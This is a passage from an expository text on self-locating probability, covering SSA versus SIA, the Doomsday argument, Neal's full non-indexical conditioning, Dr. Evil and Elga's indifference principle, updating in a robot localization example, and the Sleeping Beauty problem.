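A defender can treat the unknown lengths as another uncertainty and average over guesses about them. In a finite case with no reason to favor anyone, this gives roughly equal probabilities within each world. It doesn't settle how to compare a world of ten people with a world of ninety, because that depends on whether the shortest addresses are more like numbers in a list or like coordinates. The critics warn that people tend to imagine whichever extraction program gives the answer they already preferred here. They advise against relying on the method for an important decision when it conflicts with common sense.

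## Weighing possible locations by counting observers

Rules that count observers avoid the problem of unknown program lengths, because they need only a prior probability for each world and the number of candidates in it. Let $P(w)$ be the prior probability of world $w$. Let $N_w$ be the number of its inhabitants who belong to the agent's reference class, the set of observers that the agent counts as candidates for being itself. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) assign these probabilities to being at location $i$ in world $w$:

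$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w,i) = \frac{P(w)}{N_w} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{SIA}}(w,i) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_v P(v)\,N_v}$$

Under SSA, a world's total stays the same however many candidates share it. SIA gives every candidate the whole prior weight of his world and then rescales, so a world with twice as many candidates ends up with twice the weight. With both men of the incubator in the reference class, SSA gives the same probabilities in the dark as numbered addresses did, and SIA gives the same ones as coordinates:

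| Position | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, black beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, white beard | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A man who sees that his beard is black can rule out the last row, which raises his probability of tails to 2/3 under SSA and 1/2 under SIA. His probability matches the fair coin's 1/2 only in the dark under SSA, and only in the light under SIA.

The departures grow with the number of people. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) discusses a version in which God flips a fair coin and creates one person in a red jacket if it lands heads, or the same person and a million others in blue jackets if it lands tails. For someone who can't see his jacket in the dark, SIA gives odds of 1,000,001 to 1 for tails. Once he sees that his jacket is red, SIA gives even odds, but SSA gives 1,000,001 to 1 for heads. A designer therefore can't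 avoid extreme confidence by switching from one rule to the other.

Once an agent has data $D$, what matters is the number $n_w$ of candidates in each world who have exactly those data:

$$P_{\text{SSA}}(w \mid D) \propto P(w)\,\frac{n_w}{N_w} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{SIA}}(w \mid D) \propto P(w)\,n_w$$

The size of the reference class no longer appears in the formula for SIA. Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that any class gives the same result if it includes everyone who could have observed what the agent observed. The size always remains in the formula for SSA, so the choice of class can change the result. If a man who sees that his beard is black counts only black-bearded men as candidates, SSA gives tails a probability of 1/2 instead of 2/3.

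### The Doomsday argument

Most of the resistance to SSA comes from an argument about human extinction that Neal traces to the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* presents its premise as a corollary of SSA. If $N$ people will ever live and $R$ is your place in the order of births, then every place is equally likely to be yours:

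$$P(R = r \mid N = n) = \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for } r \le n$$

*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki, 2021) cites an estimate that about 109 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you find the two equally likely on ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and so on. Your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable if the total is 200 billion as it is if the total is 200 trillion, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Even if you had started with 90 percent confidence in the larger total, you would end with 99.1 percent confidence in the smaller one.

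The same calculation applies to facts unrelated to births. Neal imagines a Himalayan village of about 100 people who learn that they live higher up than anyone else. They have no idea whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the same reasoning, they should favor a few million by a factor of a thousand, because a person is that much less likely to be among the highest 100 in the larger population.

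Lacki objects that such inferences are too strong. A civilization that spread between galaxies might number more than $10^{50}$ people, so the argument can count against a long future by a factor of more than $10^{40}$. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a given set of astronomical data is a hoax. If astronomers reported a society that filled a galaxy, a believer in the argument would have to conclude that the data were faked. Lacki adds that the same reasoning leads to solipsism, because it favors a world that contains only you over one in which you are among 100 billion observers by a factor of 100 billion.

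SSA can also conflict with the known chances of future events. Suppose you are the only person who has ever lived, and you are about to toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, a machine will create a million more people. If the reference class includes all of these people, SSA makes you almost certain that the coin will land heads, since otherwise you would probably have been one of the later people. You could apparently make any event almost certain by resolving to start the machine unless the event happens. Bostrom's *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* presents several thought experiments in which using SSA with the universal reference class, which includes every observer, has counterintuitive consequences.

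Narrowing the reference class can avoid these results. If the class includes only people born before 2100, and humanity survives until then on both hypotheses, the class has the same number of members on both, so your birth rank favors neither. According to Neal, Bostrom compares choosing a class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians accept as partly subjective. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world, and so shouldn't influence what anyone believes about human extinction.

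The reference class can't be too narrow either. In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues for SSA partly on the grounds that cosmologists need some such rule to derive observable consequences from their theories. But in Srednicki and Hartle's red and blue universe, observers who see red learn nothing from it if their reference class includes only observers who see red. The class must therefore be wide enough for observations to count as evidence but narrow enough to avoid the Doomsday argument, and there is no agreed principle for choosing a class between these limits.

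### The Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA cancels the Doomsday argument exactly. The larger world starts with 1,000 times the weight because it contains 1,000 times as many people, and it loses that advantage when you learn your birth rank. In the notation above, $n_w$ is 1 in both worlds, since each contains one person with your rank and your memories. Lacki still finds the starting point absurd, because nobody begins by thinking a galactic future is $10^{20}$ times as likely as extinction in 2100 and then returns to even odds on learning that the year is 2021.

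In other cases, no later observation cancels the initial advantage. Bostrom's best-known example concerns two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. In Burock's shortened version, one theory implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA says the second theory is a trillion times more likely, so the physicists don't need to run an experiment. If they run it anyway and the result favors the smaller universe by a million to one, her rule still favors the larger universe by a million to one. Neal notes that she could dismiss almost any contrary result, because the chance that an experiment was fraudulent or incompetent is surely greater than one in a trillion.

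A theory can also gain this advantage easily. Neal points out that supporters of the smaller universe could restore even odds by adding a trillion similar but unobservable universes to their theory. He grants that this is inelegant but thinks inelegance is a minor problem compared with odds of a trillion to one.

When the number of observers has no upper limit, SIA may fail to give any probabilities. Suppose that world 1 has 2 observers, world 2 has 4, and world $k$ has $2^k$ observers and a prior probability of $2^{-k}$. The prior probabilities add up to one. But the SIA weight of every world is $2^{-k} \times 2^k = 1$, so the sum of the weights is infinite and the agent can't rescale them into probabilities, even though each world is finite. If the prior gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers the agent could be, that world outweighs all the finite ones together.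 The agent would then be certain that it lives in an infinite world. If there were two such worlds, one with a person in every room and the other with a person in every second room, it would have no way to compare them.

SSA also breaks down here. If a world has infinitely many members of the reference class but only finitely many observers with your data, then $n_w/N_w$ is zero, and you become certain that you are not in that world. If infinitely many observers have your data, the ratio is undefined.

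### Whether your existence is evidence

Defenders of SIA admit that the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion is hard to accept, but argue that the alternatives are worse. They imagine two theories in which Earth lies at the center of a sphere full of observers. The sphere is a trillion times as populous on one theory as on the other, and everybody except us can see that they are not at the center. SIA favors neither theory, because both contain the same number of observers who could be us. Under SSA with all observers in the reference class, the smaller sphere becomes about a trillion times more likely. A philosopher who accepts this version of SSA would therefore also try to overrule the physicists.

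They add that the original inference is the incubator case on a larger scale. Someone who gives heads 2/3 in the dark because heads creates two men instead of one has no obvious reason to stop reasoning this way when heads creates a trillion. They compare this to the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, that enough barely good lives can outweigh any smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept that conclusion because every theory that avoids it seems to imply something worse. Infinite worlds also cause trouble for expected utility theory, but people still use it.

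Neal argues that two parties who share all their information should agree, and he uses this as a test that doesn't depend on how strange a conclusion feels. He applies it to a theory by the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, on which Earth-like planets form only in one zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a tenth of the galaxy's stars, a rival theory allows such planets everywhere, and you initially find the two theories equally plausible. Under SIA you favor the rival by 10 to 1, because it implies ten times as many observers. You then measure the Sun's position, find it inside the zone, and return to even odds. Under SSA you start at even odds, and the measurement leads you to favor Marochnik's theory by 10 to 1.

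Now suppose that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in the Sun discover that it has an inhabited planet. This is ten times as likely on the rival theory, so they favor that theory by 10 to 1. When they learn that the Sun is in the zone, they return to even odds, in agreement with the humans who used SIA. In the same way, a biologist who finds a fish species in an acidic lake can't conclude that the species lives only in acidic lakes.

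The humans who use SSA can agree with the star-beings again if each group includes the other in its reference class. But their conclusion about planets then depends on how many star-beings there are. If there are a dozen per star, both groups favor Marochnik by 10 to 1, and if there are trillions, both end at even odds. Neal takes this as strong evidence for SIA's answers when theories disagree about how densely observers are spread. He finds no such support when the theories disagree about the size of the universe, because the star-beings would then share the philosopher's conclusion.

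The best reply to SIA is to dispute its premise that an agent's existence is evidence for a larger population. Burock compares two situations in a forest. In the first, the forest contains either a pack of 5 wolves or a pack of 10, with equal probability, and someone is certain to show you a wolf. Seeing it is no evidence of the pack's size, so the probability of 10 stays at 1/2. In the second, both packs live in the forest and you happen to spot a wolf. The probability that it comes from the larger pack is 2/3. Burock argues that applying SIA means treating rival theories of the universe like two packs in the same forest, although only one can be true.

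A defender of SIA can answer that although somebody was certain to exist on either theory, *you* were not. Suppose the wolf you were shown has a rare scar. A pack of 10 is about twice as likely as a pack of 5 to include a wolf with the scar, so learning that the pack includes one favors the larger pack. But a randomly chosen wolf is equally likely to have the scar in either pack, so learning that the wolf you were shown has it favors neither. Whether your existence counts as evidence depends on which of these two facts is more like your knowledge of yourself.

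### Full non-indexical conditioning

Under Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), an agent updates on the fact that someone with exactly its memories exists, and ignores the further fact that this someone is itself. The agent uses all of its memories, however irrelevant they seem, and doesn't need a reference class.

He explains the word "full" with an experiment in which you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 5 percent to 6.9 percent. But you also know that a subject with your age, hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding got this sequence. Each further detail makes such a person rarer, and the chance that the experiment includes one becomes almost exactly proportional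 to the number of subjects. The probability of 20 subjects then rises to 9.5 percent, the same as under SIA.

In general, suppose that each of $N_w$ observers has an independent chance $\epsilon$ of having your memories. The probability that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^{N_w}$$

which is close to $\epsilon N_w$ when that product is small and close to 1 when it is large. With $\epsilon$ set to one in a trillion, two theories that are equally likely beforehand fare as follows:

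| Observers on the two theories | Chance that someone has your memories | Probability of the larger world |
|---|---|---|
| A million or a billion | 0.000001 or 0.001 | 99.9% |
| A trillion or a quadrillion | 0.63 or 1 | 61% |
| A quadrillion or a quintillion | 1 or 1 | 50% |

FNC therefore agrees with SIA until the worlds are large enough to make a person with your memories likely. For human beings, such worlds would have to be enormous. Neal allows one bit of memory for each of the brain's $10^{11}$ neurons, which gives about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible sets of memories. He generously estimates that the observable universe has room for $10^{42}$ observers over its whole history.

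FNC leaves the philosopher's presumption in place within that range, but Neal shows that real observations can limit it. For example, we remember no contact with extraterrestrials. A theory on which intelligent life arises easily makes someone like us more likely to evolve, but also makes it more likely that another species would have arrived first or made itself known. In his model, the two effects balance when the expected number of species that interfere with us is one.

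In an infinite universe, someone with your memories is certain to exist whichever theory is true, so FNC can't distinguish between theories. Even a careful measurement doesn't help, because somewhere an observer remembers getting the same result by mistake. Neal's interim solution is to ignore infinity, which he says everyone does in daily life. This may be reasonable for a physicist with a lifetime of memories, but a machine with little memory may have the same problem in a much smaller, finite world. If a robot has 20 random bits in its memory, a world with a few million similar robots almost certainly contains another with the same bits.

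Exact copies cause a further problem for FNC, even in a small world. In the corridor, world $w_1$ has one robot and $w_2$ has two identical ones, and each world has a prior probability of 1/2. Both worlds are certain to contain a robot with these data, so FNC leaves $w_1$ at 1/2. Suppose every robot then records one random bit. The chance that some robot recorded a 0 is 1/2 in $w_1$ and 3/4 in $w_2$, so a robot that recorded a 0 gives $w_1$ a probability of 2/5, as does a robot that recorded a 1. With more random bits, the probability falls toward 1/3, the answer that SIA gives, even though the bits are unrelated to the number of robots.

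If there is no noise, the probability of $w_1$ stays at 1/2 when the touch sensor on the robot's left side fires, because both worlds contain a robot at cell 8 with the box on its left. When the sensor doesn't fire, the probability drops to zero. The robot can therefore foresee that reading the sensor might lower its confidence in being alone but can never raise it. Neal sets such cases aside by assuming that no two observers have the same memories, an assumption that suits people better than software.

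### Dr. Evil and the principle of indifference

FNC gives probabilities only for worlds, so one of two exact copies can't use it to work out how likely he is to be the original. For such cases, the philosopher Adam Elga proposed that centered worlds deserve equal credence (degree of confidence) if they belong to the same possible world and their occupants have indistinguishable experiences. In his example, the villain Dr. Evil is about to attack the Earth from his base when he receives a message. Its senders have created a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. The duplicate is reading the same message. By Elga's principle, each of them should be 50 percent confident that he is the duplicate, so Dr. Evil has a selfish reason to surrender.

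Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that nothing rationally requires the 50 percent, or any other number. She calls uncertainty about one's location "superficial" if the possible locations belong to different possible worlds, and "pure" if they all belong to the same one. If someone wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is, her uncertainty is superficial, because each possible time belongs to a world in which she slept for a different length of time. In the corridor, a robot's uncertainty is superficial if it can't tell whether it is the only robot or the one at cell 8 of $w_2$. Its uncertainty is pure if it knows that $w_2$ is actual but not which of the two robots it is.

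Pure uncertainty requires that "I" be the only way to pick out the person without already saying where she is. Adlam imagines two copies of a woman, one on the left with blue hair and one on the right with green hair. Neither has looked in a mirror, so neither knows which copy she is, and this uncertainty is pure. But if one of the dyes stings, and the copies don't know which, then the one with sore eyes can ask what colour hair the copy with sore eyes has. Her uncertainty is then superficial, because this is an ordinary question about the world.

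When uncertainty is superficial, some physical process determines the answer, and knowledge of that process can guide the probabilities. For example, someone who wakes up unsure of the time can use facts about how long people sleep. Physical events also produced both Dr. Evil and his duplicate, but no further process determined which of them is "I".

Adlam uses this difference to challenge the idea that equal probabilities are the natural default. The outcomes of a die roll can be divided into six faces or into "1" and "not 1", and it would be a mistake to give the second pair equal probabilities. The symmetry of the die and the way people throw it are the reasons to divide by face, and if the die is loaded, even the six faces shouldn't get equal probabilities. A pure case has no process like the throw, so there is no reason to give each person an equal probability rather than divide the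 possibilities some other way.

Adlam illustrates this with a case adapted from the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of a woman are numbered 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers. On waking, each must guess her own number. If every copy gets equal weight, the best guess is 1, with a 40 percent chance of being right. If the copies are weighted by body mass, and mass is proportional to the numbers, the best guess is 10, at 56 percent. Adlam holds that such weights express how much the copies care about one another's winnings, and that rationality doesn't determine what anyone should care about.

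Elga had an argument for equal shares that makes no appeal to symmetry. Experimenters put a man called Al and his duplicate Dup to sleep, toss a coin that lands heads with a probability of 10 percent, and wake both. Let $a$ be each man's probability of being Al, whatever the coin did. Now change the story so that the experimenters wake only one man, and tell him that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is Dup. He should surely give heads 10 percent, the known chance. If a man in the original story should reach the same answer on learning the same thing, then

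$$\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a + 0.9\,(1-a)} = 0.1$$

and the only solution is $a = 1/2$.

Adlam replies that the two stories differ in kind. In the changed story, the man's two possible positions are in different worlds, so his uncertainty is superficial and the coin settles his probabilities. In the original story, there are two positions in each world. She denies that a conditional probability from the original story must match what the man should believe in the changed one. This reply is consistent, but it assumes her own thesis that nothing fixes $a$. It also creates a problem for a man who sets $a$ at 0.9 and updates in the ordinary way. If he learns that he is either Al with heads or Dup with tails, which had probabilities of 0.09 each, he becomes 50 percent confident that a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads landed heads. To avoid this, he has to give up ordinary conditioning.

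Adlam is willing to do so. She recommends rules that first assign probabilities to whole worlds and then divide each world's share among the positions in it, so that purely self-locating information never changes the probabilities of the worlds. Such a rule gives tails 1/2 in the incubator before and after a man sees his black beard. It also blocks the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. Adlam thinks the philosopher was wrong to settle a question of physics by self-location alone, whatever rule she used. But a white beard would still prove heads, so the man's confidence in tails can fall but never rise, like the robot's under FNC.

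On Adlam's view, Dr. Evil may rationally be sure that he is the original and carry out his attack. His duplicate will reason the same way and suffer for it. This holds even if the senders make 999 duplicates, which many people will find harder to accept. Adlam considers a related objection. If none of 1,000 indistinguishable observers is a simulation, each can be certain that he isn't one. It would be strange if changing one of them into a simulation left the others free to believe almost anything. She answers that their certainty rested on the impersonal fact that simulations can't have these experiences, which is no longer true once there is one exception. That explains how the certainty can disappear, but not why observers who were permitted only one degree of belief about themselves should now be permitted any degree at all.

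A designer can reconcile the two arguments. Adlam allows any assignment that obeys the laws of probability, including equal shares. Elga's derivation shows that an agent that updates by conditioning must assign equal shares to respect the known chance of the coin.

### What a counting rule needs as input

None of these rules can be applied until we define what counts as an observer. Neal supposes that humanity will number at most $10^{12}$ people in all, and that $10^{16}$ intelligent beings may or may not live on Jupiter. If both kinds are in the reference class, SSA lowers the odds of life on Jupiter by a factor of about 10,000 because you are human. This result depends on how intelligent a being must be to count as an observer. Bacteria on Earth outnumber humans by a factor of about $10^{21}$, so SSA counts overwhelmingly against the hypothesis that bacteria are intelligent. SIA and FNC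 give no such result, because no bacterium has your memories.

Defining an observer by consciousness doesn't solve the problem for a machine, because the machine would need a physical test for consciousness. Adlam suspects that a rule giving one share to each consciousness lets dualism in "through the back door". Burock notes that the arithmetic works equally well for marbles, and sees no reason to reserve it for minds. A designer who uses SIA can choose a less demanding count, the number of physical processes that receive the agent's data, but must still decide whether a computer two atoms thick runs one such process or two.

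The designer must also specify which data have to match. Two robots may store temperatures of 20.13 and 20.14 degrees while their reasoning programs receive only 20.1. If the rule compares the stored values, each robot's description fits only that robot. If it compares what the reasoning programs receive, the robots are indistinguishable and the rule must divide the probability between them. A serial number that the program can read would distinguish them, but only if the robot's world model also records where the robot with each number is.

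For infinite worlds, the rule needs a measure, a way to assign shares when counting fails. Suppose a world contains infinitely many blue rooms and infinitely many red ones, each with one identical person inside. If an agent lists the rooms as blue, red, blue, red and so on, about half of the people in any long stretch are in blue rooms. If it lists them as blue, blue, red, blue, blue, red, the proportion is about two thirds, though both lists include every room. The agent could count outward from some point in space, which requires choosing the point, or weight the rooms by the length of their descriptions, which requires choosing a machine to interpret the descriptions. Adlam cites the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that even if physics singled out one measure, this wouldn't by itself show that an agent's probabilities should follow it. Adlam holds that the same is true of head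 counts in finite worlds.

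## Updating the belief as time passes and memory is lost

An agent can get its first probabilities about where it is from program lengths and counting rules. It then has to revise them as it moves, as time passes and, in the hardest cases, as it forgets. Nobody disputes how to do this for a single robot with a correct map and an intact memory.

### A robot on a ring

A robot is in a ring of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, so one step up from cell 5 leads back to cell 1. Cells 1, 2 and 4 have doors. The robot's sensor reports "door" with probability 0.8 in a cell with a door and 0.2 elsewhere. The robot starts with no information about its location. Its sensor reports "door", it moves up one cell, and the sensor reports "door" again.

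Engineers use a Bayes filter for such problems. The filter handles each reading $o$ by Bayes' rule, as the robot in the corridor did with its touch sensor. After each move, it also shifts every probability one cell up, to where the robot would now be. Together, a move and a reading turn the old probabilities $b$ into

$$b'(x) \propto P(o \mid x)\, b(x-1)$$

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
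|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| After the first "door" | 4/14 | 4/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 | 1/14 |
| After moving up one cell | 1/14 | 4/14 | 4/14 | 1/14 | 4/14 |
| After the second "door" | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Cell 2 is the most likely location because it is the only cell that has a door and is just above another cell with a door.

The belief "I am at cell 2" can become true or false when the robot moves, but here the robot doesn't need such beliefs. It knows it has moved exactly once, so it is at cell 2 now if and only if it started at cell 1, and where it started never changes. The chance of two "door" readings is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it started at cell 1 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it started anywhere else. Ordinary conditioning on the two readings therefore gives a probability of 1/2 that it started at cell 1 and 1/8 for each other cell, which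 matches the last row of the table.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) gives two conditions under which an agent can always update in this way. Halpern calls a complete history of a system a "run", and a run together with a time a "point". A point is much like a centered world without the marked individual. The first condition, synchrony, is that the agent always knows the time, so it never confuses points at different times. The second, perfect recall, is that it forgets nothing. If both hold, the agent's probability for any fact about the whole run changes only by conditioning on what it learns.

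Uncertainty about movement doesn't violate either condition. If the wheels fail to turn one time in ten, the probability that the robot ends in cell 2 falls from 50 to 47 percent, but the calculation is of the same kind. A second identical robot on the ring would bring back the problem of dividing confidence between copies. Removing the robot's clock or memory causes a different problem.

### Beliefs that go out of date

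The standard rule for updating beliefs is conditionalization, which sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability given everything learned since. It works well for a die roll, where someone who learns that a fair die came up odd should raise the probability of a three from 1/6 to 1/3.

Conditioning fails for "it is now noon". At eleven o'clock, an agent with a reliable clock gives this a probability of zero, and conditioning can never raise a probability from zero. When noon comes, the agent's new evidence, "the clock now reads twelve", also had a probability of zero, so conditioning on it would require dividing by zero. This happens because, as Meacham explains in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, conditioning only removes possibilities, but someone who watches a clock change from 6:00 to 6:01 also has to add one.

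The robot on the ring would make a less visible version of this mistake if it conditioned on both readings but didn't shift its probabilities after moving. It would give cells 1, 2 and 4 a probability of 32 percent each and the other two cells 2 percent each. It would be treating "I am at cell 1" as one claim that both readings tested, although it took the readings at different cells.

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, repairs the rule by limiting it to agents that have stayed certain of everything they were certain of before. He then extends it to claims that go out of date by having the agent first translate them into claims that don't. In his example, Olga wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m." The clock must have reset during the night, but she is sure that it is at most a few hours off. She goes back to sleep, and when she wakes again, the clock reads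 "2 p.m." The problem is how confident she should be that it is now afternoon.

Olga knows that this is her second awakening, so for her "it is now afternoon" is equivalent to "it is afternoon when Olga wakes for the second time". She already had a probability for the latter claim at her first awakening, and she can condition it on the clock reading 2 p.m. at her second. If she thought there was a 10 percent chance that the clock was more than two hours fast, and the reading doesn't change that chance, she should now be 90 percent confident that it is afternoon. The method requires a description that the agent is certain picks out the present moment. The robot on the ring also had one, "the time just after my first move".

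Meacham proposes that the agent keep fixed prior weights for all centered worlds and recalculate its probabilities from them using only its present evidence. The agent can then reconsider possibilities it had ruled out. He credits Frank Arntzenius with a case that requires this. A coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by sea, the guardians will replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and on the mountain road you are certain of heads. Once you arrive, your memories would be the same either way, so your probability for heads should drop to 1/2, although you have forgotten nothing.

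An agent can rescale its weights in two ways when possibilities are added or ruled out. Suppose it has two possible worlds, $A$ and $B$, with two possible positions in each, and gives each position 1/4. It then rules out one of the positions in $A$. Under what Meacham calls centered conditionalization, the three remaining positions get 1/3 each, so the probability of $A$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Meacham favours compartmentalized conditionalization, which keeps $A$ at 1/2 and gives all of that to its remaining position. Adlam recommends a rule of this kind.

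Neither rule links one moment to the next. World $A$ at 6:00 and world $A$ at 6:01 are separate possibilities, and an agent could give them unrelated weights, so its beliefs could change abruptly just because a minute had passed. Meacham concludes that the agent also needs a continuity principle, which carries weight from old positions to new ones. On the ring, the shift after each move carried the weight forward.

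### Agents that don't know the time

Halpern arrives at a similar pair of rules by considering an agent that can't tell two times apart. Such an agent's present evidence may match more points in some runs than in others. A dividing rule, which Halpern and Mark Tuttle proposed in 1993, gives each run its usual probability and divides it among the run's matching points. A multiplying rule gives every matching point the full probability of its run and then rescales, so a run with two matching points counts twice. Halpern proves that the rules agree exactly when every possible run contains the same number of matching points. An agent that always knows the time, like the robot on the ring, has one matching point in each possible run, so both rules give it the same probabilities.

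Not knowing the time doesn't by itself make the rules give different answers. Halpern discusses a case, which Arntzenius credits to John Collins, of a prisoner with two clocks. Clock A initially reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m. Both run perfectly, but only one shows the right time, and the prisoner thinks each is equally likely to be right. A fair coin decides whether the light goes out at midnight (heads) or stays on (tails). Later the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is still on. This rules out the case where clock B is right and the coin landed heads. The other three cases are equally likely, so heads has a probability of 1/3 under either rule.

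The case still conflicts with a common test of rationality, which requires present confidence to equal the average of the confidence one expects to have later. When the true time is 11:30, the prisoner will assign heads a probability of 1/3 if clock A is right. If clock B is right, the clocks will then read 10:30 and 11:30, and he will assign heads 1/2. The average is 5/12, but he assigns heads 1/2 at the start of the evening. Halpern answers that the prisoner never knows when it is 11:30, so he can't use his belief at that moment as a guide. If the prisoner knows that clock A is right and is unsure only about the jailer's clock, his beliefs pass the test. At 11:30 the light is on with probability 3/4, in which case he assigns heads 1/3, and off with probability 1/4, in which case he is certain of heads, so the average is 1/2, the same as his initial confidence.

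### Sleeping Beauty

The two rules give different answers when a world contains several moments that the agent can't tell apart. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) introduced philosophers to the best-known case, which comes from game theory. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. The awakenings feel exactly alike, and she knows the whole plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

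| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| David Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfers | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If awakenings take the place of observers, SIA gives Elga's numbers and SSA gives Lewis's.

Elga first supposes that Beauty learns the coin landed tails. She would then have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday, so the two tails awakenings are equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, heads and tails would also be equally likely. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so waiting until Monday night to toss the coin shouldn't affect her answer, and an untossed fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. All three awakenings therefore have a probability of 1/3. Frequencies also support this answer, because if the researchers repeat the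 experiment many times, about a third of all awakenings follow heads.

The main objection is that Beauty changes her mind for no reason. On Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2, though she knows she will give it 1/3 when she wakes. Elga accepts that this breaks Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which someone who is certain of her future opinion, and expects neither new information nor a lapse of reason, should already hold that opinion. The change looks worse in Halpern's version, where the coin lands heads 99 percent of the time and tails leads to 9,900 awakenings. Beauty then goes to sleep almost certain of heads and wakes 99 percent confident of tails.

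Elga replies that the date's relevance to the coin changes. On Sunday, whether the time is 1:01 or 1:02 makes no difference to the probability of heads. When Beauty wakes, heads has a probability of 1/2 if it is Monday and zero if it is Tuesday, and her answer is a weighted average of the two. The 9,900 awakenings look less strange in these terms. In 100 such experiments, there will be about 99 awakenings after heads and 9,900 after tails. But neither frequencies nor bets settle the question. The coin still lands heads in 99 of the 100 experiments, and Halpern notes that either an awakening or an experiment could count as a trial. Similarly, the best odds depend on whether bets pay per awakening or per experiment.

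### One half, and then two thirds

David Lewis replied to Elga in 2001 that only new relevant evidence should change a belief. On waking, Beauty learns only that it is Monday or Tuesday, which he thinks has no bearing on the coin, so her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. If she then learns that it is Monday, she should raise it to 2/3 by ordinary conditioning, because she can rule out the possibility that the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

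Suppose the researchers toss the fair coin on Monday night. Once Lewis's Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence that the coin will land heads is 2/3, even though nobody has tossed it yet. Lewis must treat "it is Monday" as evidence about the outcome, which would excuse her from following the known chance. The news does rule out a Tuesday awakening, which happens only if the coin lands tails. But an experimenter who is with her on Monday evening and has told her everything he knows will put heads at 1/2, and it is hard to say what she knows about the coin that he doesn't.

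Titelbaum argues against Lewis without relying on known chances. Beauty knows the date on Sunday and on Monday evening, so at both times she can translate every claim about "today" into one that doesn't go out of date. In those terms, she has learned nothing between the two times, so her probability for heads must be the same at both. Lewis agrees that this probability rises when she learns on Monday what day it is, so it must have been lower on Monday morning than on Sunday.

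Titelbaum's second argument gives Beauty a description of the present when she wakes. In "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a fair die on Sunday night. If the result is odd, he leaves red paper in her room on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday, and if it is even, he does the reverse. She wakes and sees red. She can now call today "the red-paper day" and look back at what she believed on Sunday about being awake on that day. After tails she was sure to be, and after heads she had a 1/2 chance. Conditioning gives

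$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

Blue paper would have given the same result. Titelbaum thinks the papers can't affect the right answer because the die is independent of the coin, so Beauty should say 1/3 without them too. A defender of Lewis would have to say either that the papers do change the right answer or that "the red-paper day" can't be substituted for "today".

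### One half both times

Double-halfers keep the probability of heads at 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and when she learns that it is Monday. Meacham's compartmentalized rule and Halpern's dividing rule both give this result. It avoids Elga's drop to 1/3 on waking and Lewis's strange 2/3 confidence that a coin not yet tossed will land heads. But if Beauty wakes with probability 1/2 for heads and Monday, 1/4 for tails and Monday, and 1/4 for tails and Tuesday, then her probability of heads given Monday is 2/3. She therefore seems to violate conditioning when she learns that it is Monday and answers 1/2.

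Bostrom (2007) denies that she does. *Sleeping beauty and self-location* presents this position as a "hybrid" that keeps the attractive features of the other two. As Titelbaum reports the argument, Beauty learns both that it is Monday and that somebody has told her so today, and she has to condition on both. Titelbaum replies that the second fact makes no difference. In his version of the experiment, the researchers tell her the date at every awakening, so she learns from the extra fact only that the time for the announcement has passed.

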